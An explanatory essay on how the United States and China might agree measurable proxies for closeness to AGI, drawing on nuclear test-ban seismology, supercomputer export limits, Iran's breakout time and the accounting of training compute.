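# Compute limits, task horizons and AI research tests as agreed measures of closeness to AGI

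## Why rival states would want an agreed measure of closeness to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and both governments now treat the effort as a matter of national security. They worry about accidents, terrorism and the balance of power. A state whose AI could do science and plan military operations far better than any human staff might gain an advantage that its rivals could never undo. The AGI threshold is the point at which a state's AI would give it that advantage. Nobody knows where the threshold lies, and states have reasons to place it differently.

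Nobody can measure the distance to AGI directly, but negotiators could measure proxies for it, such as the amount of computation that goes into a model or the difficulty of the tasks it can finish. An agreement would set a trigger value for a proxy. Once a project passed that value, the state behind it would have to declare the project, open it to inspection or stop it. As of December 2026, the United States and China have announced neither a proxy nor a trigger.

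### How fear of a rival's lead can end in sabotage

The best-known account of the danger is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. It argues that a state that is falling behind has a motive to stop the leading state's project whichever outcome it thinks likelier. If the leading state builds a vastly superhuman AI and loses control of it, everyone is in danger. If the leading state keeps control, everyone else is at its mercy.

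The motive is urgent because a small lead could grow quickly. Hendrycks and his co-authors use the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research that AI systems carry out without human researchers. In their example, an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace is copied 10,000 times, which nominally gives the labour of a million researchers. Progress would rise by much less, because the copies would still have to wait for experiments and share chips, and the paper supposes a speed-up of only ten times overall. That would fit a decade of development into a year. If a rival is one year behind when the leader's recursion begins, it will reach the same starting point twelve months later, when the leader is ten years ahead at the old pace.

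We can only guess what the leader could do with ten years, but Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue others, for example by wrecking their power grids with a cyberweapon, while their nuclear deterrent stayed intact. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also neutralise that deterrent, perhaps by locating every missile submarine or building a working missile defence. A government that finds even the lesser advantage intolerable will set the AGI threshold earlier than one that worries only about its nuclear forces.

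Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that preventive sabotage, an attack meant to stop a rival's AI programme before it reaches the AGI threshold, is easy enough for every great power to expect it. A state might begin with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly spoil a training run. It could escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling and power systems, then missile strikes on data centres, then wider hostilities. Burying a data centre would help little. They estimate that construction would take three to five times as long, at a cost of several hundred billion dollars, and the site would remain open to hackers and disloyal staff. Since each side can wreck the other's project, the threat of sabotage should deter both from bidding for a monopoly. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear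 age, and think it already holds by default, without a treaty.

There are precedents. According to the same paper, the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of possible AI regimes, adds Allied sabotage of the German bomb project, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's nuclear programme.

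A little arithmetic shows where a measure would come in. Let *L* be the harm a state expects if its rival crosses the AGI threshold, *C* the cost of attacking (retaliation, lost trade, the risk of war), and *e* the chance that an attack succeeds. Let *p* be the probability that the rival will cross before there is another chance to stop it. Attacking looks worthwhile when

$$p \times e \times L > C.$$

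With *L* = 100, *C* = 20 and *e* = 0.8, the break-even value of *p* is 25%. Suppose the state's intelligence services can only place *p* between 5% and 40%. A cautious government plans for 40% and attacks. If shared measurements narrowed the range to between 5% and 15%, the same government would not attack. These figures are invented, and leaders do not reason this neatly. But the decision does depend on *p*, which is a belief about someone else's laboratory. The deterrence argument also depends on beliefs, since a state should expect an attack if any rival *believes* its project is too dangerous. A harmless project can therefore provoke an attack by mistake. An accurate measure would not always make an attack less likely, because it might put *p* at 35%, and a published trigger may itself invite attack.

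### What the deterrence argument leaves undefined

Critics have mostly disputed the claim that this standoff would be stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, which would be better than a race, but objects that it risks escalation. If better surveillance makes covert sabotage impractical and AI projects become very hard to hack, the paper argues, missile strikes will be the only threat left and the peace will be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues consider such strikes a last resort and probably unnecessary. Who is right depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in computer security, which could change from year to year.

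*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's projects and to have the means to sabotage them. Seeing enough seems the harder problem. From a satellite, a data centre where AI systems are designing their successors looks much like one answering customers' questions. The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weak here because a state that threatens nuclear retaliation can wait for an unmistakable act, the launch of missiles, while a state that threatens preventive sabotage has to act first, based on a forecast.

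The deterrence paper lists the definition of escalation thresholds among the "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and have no final solution. It also recommends inspections so that states can tell destabilizing projects from ordinary AI services, and suggests that AI inspectors could examine code on site and report only whether a project complies. But the inspectors would need to know what counts as destabilizing, and the paper's escalation ladder grades the attacks, from espionage up to war, but not the projects that would provoke them. Hendrycks and his co-authors dismiss a voluntary moratorium as toothless because nobody could verify it. Inspections have a similar weakness until both sides agree on what the inspectors should measure.

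### Why "AGI" cannot serve as the line

Published definitions of AGI differ too much for states to adopt the simplest rule, which would require a state to stop, or call in inspectors, before its AI becomes AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Whether a system meets that definition depends on the labour market, including wages and which jobs count.

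*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades AI systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. A "Competent" AGI matches at least the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks. An "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The lowest level of AGI, "Emerging", is roughly equal to an unskilled person, and the paper put ChatGPT at that level. A treaty signed that year banning "AGI" on this scale, without naming a level, would therefore have prohibited a system already in use.

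*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and a larger group of co-authors, tries to measure closeness to AGI with a single number. It defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides that skill into ten abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, including mathematics, working memory, vision and hearing, and gives each a tenth of the marks. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%, with no marks for storing long-term memories.

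A percentage looks much easier for negotiators to use, but the weights are a problem. A system with full marks in eight abilities and none in vision or hearing would score 80% and so not count as AGI, but it could still read papers, write code and run experiments on its own successors, which is the work that motivates the deterrence argument. All three definitions also describe a single system, whereas the AGI threshold concerns whether one state has an irreversible lead over its rivals. If two rivals both reached 100% in the same month, neither would have such a lead, but a state that reached 75% two years before anyone else, with enough chips to run a million copies, might.

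Official language has recently made the problem worse. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence". Researchers normally reserve that term for a hypothetical intellect beyond the best human minds. The order gives it the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in federal law (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, including a program that suggests films. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*), but the scope of federal law will not change until Congress amends the statutes (the law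 firm Wiley, 2026, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*).

### How developers make a model, and where they can measure it

The proxies that could replace the word "AGI" come from different stages of building and using a model. A large language model begins as a network of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next in enormous quantities of text. The resulting model can continue a passage but is not much use as an assistant until developers give it further training, called post-training. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Running the finished model is called inference. This also takes computation, and a model often does better on a hard problem when its operator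 lets it use more. Testers measure what a model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

Inputs are the easiest of these to count. The main one is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need tens of thousands of specialized chips and as much electricity as a town. But training compute is only loosely linked to danger, because a developer with better methods gets a more capable model from the same number of operations.

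Pretraining loss, the average error a pretrained model makes when it predicts text it has not seen, measures ability somewhat more directly than a count of operations does. A lower loss means that the model has learned more, by whatever method, so it reflects improvements in algorithms that a count of operations misses. But someone has to run the model on an agreed text inside the developer's premises, because an inspector cannot work out the loss from a power meter. The figure also leaves out whatever post-training adds.

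Tests of ability come closest to measuring what rivals fear. Testers can estimate a model's task horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured in the time a skilled human would need. They can also give the model problems from AI research. These tests are the most awkward measures to use in a treaty because they require access to the rival's best model, the scores depend on how hard the testers try to bring out good performance, and an honest result shows a state's adversary what its AI can do. Across the three families, the measures that two suspicious governments could check most easily track the danger least closely.

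### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Talks between the two leading AI powers became regular in 2026. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Neither side gave much detail. Part of the American case for talking was to gather intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports an argument by Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, that dialogue helps Washington see where China is going with AI, including its vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. A Chinese official who read this would have a reason to share less, and any proxy that depends on disclosure will meet the same reluctance.

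Meanwhile, the US government was developing a domestic measure that outsiders could not see. On June 2, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary pre-release review of "covered frontier models", according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Three months later the framework behind the review was still confidential, and ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, sent the president a coalition letter asking him to publish it.

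Xi came to Washington in September and urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). The summit still produced two standing arrangements, a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. Both governments announced the channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026), and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Outside analysts have asked the dialogue to settle such definitions. The White House also said that both leaders would call the technology super intelligence,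 a term whose American definition covers film suggestions as well as the systems both governments fear. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, the same day as the renaming order, together with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It is a two-page voluntary commitment between a government and its own industry, with no foreign party. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out its four layers:

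- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of the board of directors that receives the reports.

The Accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump described it as morally binding. It could still matter to a later treaty, because companies that already monitor capabilities and admit auditors would have records for a foreign inspector to check. For now, companies do not have to use a common scale in those records, and no Chinese company has joined the Accord.

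Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Trump said they had also discussed superintelligence, but he did not define it. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. The day after the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The rule covers only how armed forces use AI, so a state could follow it fully and still cross the AGI threshold.

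None of these agreements, as officials and reporters have described them, includes a metric of closeness to AGI, such as an amount of compute, a loss, a test or a score. Some domestic laws do set compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's 2025 frontier AI law applies above 10²⁶. Both laws regulate companies, which have to answer to courts and regulators in a way that a rival state does not.

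## What an agreed measure must do, and how arms control handled the same problem

Since no court or regulator can make a rival state report honestly, a proxy for use between states has to hold up when one side would like to cheat and the other expects it to. It would have to pass seven tests:

- It follows danger. The size of a laboratory's staff is easy to find out, but it tells a rival very little about what the models can do.
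- It gives warning before the danger exists. Inspectors can count chips before a training run begins, whereas a successful attack on a power grid proves a model's ability too late.
- A distrustful rival can check it. During the Cold War each superpower counted the other's missile silos from satellites and took nobody's word for the total.
- Checking it reveals little else. An electricity meter shows how hard a data centre is working but not how its engineers designed the model.
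- It is hard to game. A student who has seen the exam paper can get full marks without knowing the subject, and so can a model.
- It keeps its meaning over time. A kiloton of explosive energy does the same damage now as in 1974, while the fastest computer of 1974 is far slower than a modern telephone.
- Both sides read it alike. The word "AGI" fails this test.

How reliable verification must be depends on how much a state would gain from a violation. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) cites the American negotiator Paul Nitze's standard for missile treaties, which is that a state should be able to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the violator its benefit. That standard is harder to apply to AI, because nobody knows how large a violation must be to matter.

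The requirements for a measure also conflict. Tests of ability track danger more closely than counts of chips or power do, but they give less warning and reveal more of what the host wants to keep secret. Two states will interpret test results the same way only if they agree on the questions and scoring in advance, but a developer who has the questions can train a model on them.

Attaching a penalty to a measure makes the measure less reliable. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about central banks that had begun to set targets for the quantity of money after noticing that it moved with spending and prices. He argued that such regularities tend to collapse once officials use them for control. Goodhart's law generalizes this idea: a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

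This can happen even if nobody lies. Suppose that a model's ability is its training compute multiplied by the quality of the methods. While nobody limits compute, developers improve both together, so compute alone predicts ability quite well. If a treaty then caps compute at 100 units, a laboratory that had planned to double its compute might spend the money on methods instead and get twice as much from each operation. Inspectors would still correctly find 100 units, but the model would be twice as able. A proxy is least vulnerable to this problem when the only easy way to lower the reading is to reduce the danger itself, which was nearly true of large nuclear explosions.

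### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, banned underground nuclear tests of more than 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Each government worried about the other's next generation of warheads. The size of a test was a proxy that each could estimate with seismometers outside the other's territory.

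Seismology had little to do with the choice of a 150-kiloton limit. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Henry Kissinger then raised the offer because the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismologists could have monitored any of these three limits. Timerbaev, a Soviet negotiator, wrote in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007) that his delegation had left the figure to the two leaders and expected it to be between 100 and 300.

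The limit took effect only in 1976, and until then both sides could run tests of any size. Van der Vink and Paine report that the United States tested prototype warheads of roughly two to seven times the limit. By the time the treaty applied, each side assumed that the other already had the data it needed. An AI agreement with a start date two years off would give developers the same reason to hurry.

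To judge a test from abroad, seismologists measured its magnitude, which rises with the logarithm of the height of the waves that reach distant stations, and converted that into a yield. For large explosions the relation is

$$m_b = 3.96 + 0.8\log_{10}Y + b,$$

where *m_b* is the magnitude of the waves that travel through the body of the Earth, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *b* is a correction for the rock, which is zero for Nevada. The US government kept its own constants secret. These come from the Nevada curve that Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, published.

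The correction was the whole dispute. Hot and perhaps partly molten rock under Nevada absorbs much of the energy of passing waves, while the old, cold rock under the main Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, transmits it strongly. The same bomb therefore looked bigger if it went off in Kazakhstan. American officials had seen the effect as early as 1965, when they exploded 80 kilotons on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula turned the signal into 300. After 1976 the largest Soviet tests reached a magnitude of about 6.2. The yield that this implies depends heavily on *b*:

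| Correction *b* | Yield implied by magnitude 6.2 | Where the correction comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 630 kilotons | Nevada formula, uncorrected |
| 0.2 | about 355 kilotons | US government value, set in 1977 |
| 0.35 | about 230 kilotons | Evernden and Marsh's value for Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet Arctic site |
| 0.45 | about 173 kilotons | Evernden and Marsh's value for Semipalatinsk |

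Evernden and Marsh could check the correction against the slower surface waves that large explosions also produce, which largely bypass the hot rock. For 33 Soviet tests, the uncorrected body-wave yields were three to four times as high as the surface-wave yields. The two sets agreed when *b* was about 0.35 for one site and 0.45 for the other. Even then, five big tests averaged about 175 kilotons, which could have meant small breaches or small errors in the curve. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues, using their own calibration and a correction of 0.35, got an average close to 150 for the six largest Semipalatinsk tests, according to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report to the US Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment. Scientists who agreed that the Soviet Union was broadly complying had still not settled on one set of constants.

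The Air Force's scientific panel conceded in 1977 that some correction was necessary, but recommended about half of what the data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. This led to false alarms, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. In 1987, Hafemeister recalls, six American agencies split three to three on the charge because they disagreed about how large the correction should be. President Reagan broke the tie in favour of accusing the Soviet Union.

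Opponents of the treaty thought the correction was an excuse. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced it to avoid confronting Moscow over tests that looked like 300 kilotons. The surface waves are strong evidence against this. But people will suspect any revision that clears a rival, so negotiators would do well to agree on how to revise a measure before they know whom a revision will favour.

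Officials also misdescribed the uncertainty. American estimates were supposed to be accurate to within a factor of two, so that 95% of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 might therefore have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test has only about one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or less, and the tester cannot know beforehand whether the estimate will be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, three such tests in a row would all be measured at 150 or less about once in 64,000 attempts. A systematic error would be far more useful to a cheat. If the agreed correction had been too generous and only Moscow had known it, every Soviet test could have exceeded the limit by the same margin.

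Van der Vink and Paine believe the administration wanted to keep testing and preferred an argument about the 150-kiloton limit to one about a complete ban. They were hardly neutral, since van der Vink had directed the congressional study and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had put seismometers near the Soviet test site. But Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, also thinks politics drove the finding.

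An explosion of known size would settle the correction, and the treaty's original protocol provided for an exchange of yields from two tests in each geologically distinct area. But the exchange was due only after ratification, and senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted the measurements that this data would have improved.

The two governments got round this with the Joint Verification Experiment. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes it as the first time scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together. Both sides measured an American explosion in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on September 14. The Americans' preferred method, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushed the cable, and scientists calculated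 the yield from how fast it shortened.

With an independent measurement of the yield, seismologists can solve the formula for the correction, *b*. The Nevada curve predicts a magnitude of 5.6 for 113 kilotons, so if distant stations recorded 6.0, *b* would be 0.4. The 113-kiloton figure is Sykes and Ekstrom's estimate for the Soviet explosion in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*. They based it on seismic waves and earlier calibration curves, and it was very close to the on-site measurements.

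According to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine, the on-site cable method, CORRTEX, measured a test in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation of the limit. The Soviet news agency reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons. American officials insisted that the test was clearly below the limit, and they may well have been right, since CORRTEX was accurate only to within a factor of about 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment had already concluded that seismology could be equally accurate at a calibrated site.

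The experiment still worked politically. The "likely violation" charge disappeared in 1990, and, according to FAS, the treaty entered into force that December with new protocols. These allowed on-site measurement of planned tests above 50 kilotons and inspection above 35, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017). Hafemeister thinks the seismic evidence should have been enough by itself. The choice of method also protected secrets. The crushed-cable method was less accurate than chemical analysis of the radioactive debris, which would have given the yield to within about 10%, but the Office of Technology Assessment warned that chemical analysis might require information about the weapon's design.

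Analysts of AI can easily repeat the Nevada mistake. An American who estimates a Chinese model's ability from its training compute, using a curve fitted to American models, will be wrong if Chinese engineers get more or less ability out of each operation. Both sides could correct the curve by measuring a few of the same models, but the correction would soon be out of date because engineers change their methods every few months, while the rock under Semipalatinsk does not change. A training run also sends out no signal like the seismic waves of a 150-kiloton explosion, which seismometers all over the world detect. A violation may also gain a state more. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted a factor-of-two error because a single oversized test would have gained Moscow little, whereas one training run past the AGI threshold might be all that a state needs.

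### Export limits on supercomputers

The United States limited computer exports using a proxy that was easy to calculate but lost its meaning over time. The government wanted to keep powerful computers away from foreign weapon designers and codebreakers. From the early 1990s it rated computers by "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters could calculate this figure from the processors' specifications without running the computer.

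In 1991 the United States and Japan agreed to treat anything from 195 MTOPS upwards as a supercomputer, and in 1994 Washington raised that line to 1,500. New rules then sorted countries into groups. For civilian buyers in the group that included China, Russia and India, the level above which a seller needed a licence rose as follows:

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
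| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

That is a 27-fold increase in a little over six years, or a doubling about every 16 months. Ordinary products had caught up with the limit, so enforcing it would have meant licensing office equipment, though weapon designers were still interested in machines of 10,000 MTOPS. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer as a supercomputer on the grounds that the export rules covered it. Congress had slowed revisions by requiring a 180-day wait before an increase took effect, and later cut the wait to 60 days.

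The unit had another fault. It rated one machine at a time, and a buyer could link many small, unlicensed computers into a large one. In April 2006 the US government replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", which counts only high-precision arithmetic and weights it by the type of processor:

$$\text{APP} = 0.9\,R_{\text{vector}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{other}}$$

*R* is the peak speed in trillions of operations per second. Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a row of numbers, got the higher weight because they came closer to their theoretical speed on scientific problems. The first limit was 0.75, which a machine with ordinary processors would reach at 2.5 trillion operations per second. Officials have since had to raise that limit too.

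A limit on training compute avoids part of this trouble because it counts the operations in a whole run, however many machines share the work. But it will face the same commercial pressure. As chips become cheaper, more companies will reach any fixed number of FLOP and ask governments to raise it. Raising it may be a mistake for AI. A weapon simulation of a given quality needed roughly the same arithmetic in 2002 as in 1995, but a given amount of training compute produces a more capable model every year, so a limit meant to hold danger constant would have to fall. The United States could change its export rules more or less alone, but two rival states would have to agree on each revision of a compute limit, and the one that was ahead would have less reason to accept a lower limit.

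### Iran's breakout time

In the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six powers, American officials judged proposals by breakout time, which is how long a state would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb once it decided to. Inspectors could count the centrifuges and weigh the uranium, and the breakout time in months could be calculated from those figures.

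Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, reactor fuel usually 3% to 5%, and a weapon about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share in stages, and engineers count the effort in separative work units. The International Atomic Energy Agency takes 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a bomb, which means about 28 kilograms of uranium at 90%. Then

$$\text{breakout time} = \frac{\text{separative work still needed}}{\text{centrifuges} \times \text{work per centrifuge per year}}.$$

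The numerator is about 5,400 units if Iran starts from natural uranium and leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste. The agreement let Iran enrich with 5,060 old centrifuges, each of which does perhaps 0.9 units a year, for a total of about 4,550 a year. It also let Iran keep some 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67%, which would save about 950 units. The remaining 4,450 or so would take just under a year, in line with the one year that American officials said they had secured. Before the agreement, they had estimated two to three months.

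The stockpile matters so much because most of the enrichment effort goes into the early stages, so uranium at 60% has already had nearly all the work done. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began enriching to 60% in 2021. In early 2023 a Pentagon official told Congress that breakout would take about 12 days.

Breakout time left out most of the work of making a weapon. Iran would still have had to turn the uranium into metal, build a working device and fit it to a missile, which might have taken months to well over a year. The calculation also assumed that inspectors knew of every centrifuge, so a secret plant would have made the true time shorter. It did not account for whether Iran's leaders wanted a bomb. Once breakout time had fallen to a couple of weeks, it could hardly fall further, and governments had to argue about what it left out. When Israel attacked in June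 2025, its prime minister cited recent steps towards building a weapon, although American intelligence had stated in March that Iran was not building one. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer confirm how much enriched uranium it had, a figure the calculation required.

A similar calculation for AI would divide the compute that a dangerous model needs by the speed of a state's chips. Suppose the model needs 10²⁷ FLOP and the state has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and doing useful work 40% of the time. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so the run takes about 290 days. Governments could use such a figure to judge how long they have to respond, and inspectors could count the chips. But while physics fixes the work needed to enrich uranium, nobody knows how much compute a state needs to reach the AGI threshold, and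 better methods keep reducing it. With the same chips, the run takes 29 days if the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and almost eight years if it is 10²⁸.

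## Setting a limit on training compute

A compute limit is an amount of training compute above which a state must declare a run, get approval for it or not start it. Two governments can share such a limit only if their engineers would get roughly the same total for the same run. Engineers count compute in two ways, from the model's design and from the hardware.

### Two ways to count a training run

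Training feeds a model text in small pieces called tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. For every token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per weight to make a prediction, then roughly twice that work to calculate how each weight should change. That makes six operations per weight per token. Engineers usually call the weights parameters, and with *N* parameters and *D* tokens the training compute is

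$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D.$$

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer knows both numbers before the run begins and can declare the total in advance.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and only these active parameters count in the formula. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the active parameters, which is the correct figure, and 6 × 10²⁵ for all of them. If a treaty referred only to "parameters", its parties could argue for either figure, though the two differ by a factor of 18.

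The second method needs no knowledge of the model:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{time}.$$

Much of the literature uses NVIDIA's H100 chip as a yardstick. Its peak speed is 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. The share of that peak that chips achieve, called utilisation, is well below 100% because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. As in the breakout calculation for AI, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days.

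A rival will trust the second method more, since chips and electricity are hard to hide, but it still needs a figure for utilisation. The two totals can also differ for innocent reasons. To save memory, developers often make the chips repeat part of the calculation, which can add a third to the operations the hardware performs without changing the model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, found no standard method of measurement but thought the details were not critical, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a rule that requires companies to file reports, but less so for a treaty. The Soviet nuclear tests that Washington called likely violations appeared, on Evernden and Marsh's estimates, to exceed the agreed limit by less than a third.

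### What belongs in the total

Post-training is the largest disputed item. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They argue that the known relationships between compute and performance come from pretraining, and that developers modify a finished model too often for anyone to keep recounting its compute. Post-training also usually added only about 1% to the total in 2024. The most they had seen, apart from one small robotics model, was 14%. An extra 14% can still matter near a limit, since it would take the 9 × 10²⁴ model above to just over 10²⁵.

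The factual part of this argument is out of date. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its charts showed about as much compute going into reinforcement learning as into pretraining, so a count of pretraining alone would have missed about half the training compute. As a compromise, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose counting post-training once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. In an agreement between rivals, it would be safer to count everything that changes the weights, because a state that wanted a stronger model under a fixed limit would move its effort to whichever stage wasn't counted.

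Synthetic data is text that one model writes for training another. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so a model with 400 billion active parameters uses 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to write 5 trillion tokens. If the developer keeps only one draft in ten, getting 5 trillion usable tokens takes ten times as much compute. The introductory notes to the EU's AI Act count the compute used to generate synthetic data towards the training total, but a state could still claim that it had generated the text earlier for another purpose.

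A limit on training compute also raises the question of whether to count failed runs and the experiments that precede the final run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs about 1.25 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, so a declared run of 10²⁶ accounts for only 8% of the cluster's compute for the year. Some of the rest will go to serving customers and some to experiments, which leave no dangerous model behind but teach the engineers how to build the next one. A workable rule might add a failed run to the total only when the final model inherits its weights.

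A developer could also train several models, keep each below the limit and combine them. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, observed that neither the American nor the European rules of the time made clear whether the limit applied to a single model or to a whole system of several models working together. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a related method, model expansion, in which engineers enlarge a trained model and continue training it. They estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train from scratch. Adding up the compute used to train every model that went into the final one would cover simple cases of both methods, but not separate models that only exchange messages.

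Finally, a limit on training compute needs to specify which number formats it covers and how to count them. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and some chips can train with integers, which are not floating-point numbers. American rules have counted "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU's threshold is defined only in floating-point operations. Negotiators could close both gaps with one sentence in the agreement.

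### The limits already in law

| Law | Line | Status in December 2026 | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force; duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | The developer must publish a report on the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents; large companies must also publish a safety framework |
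| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | Duties close to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 | The developer had to tell the government about the run, its safety tests and its protection of the weights |

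None of these thresholds forbids a training run. In Europe, a developer above 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. There are also signs of interest in China, where a model AI law drafted by scholars in 2024 included compute among the criteria for stricter oversight.

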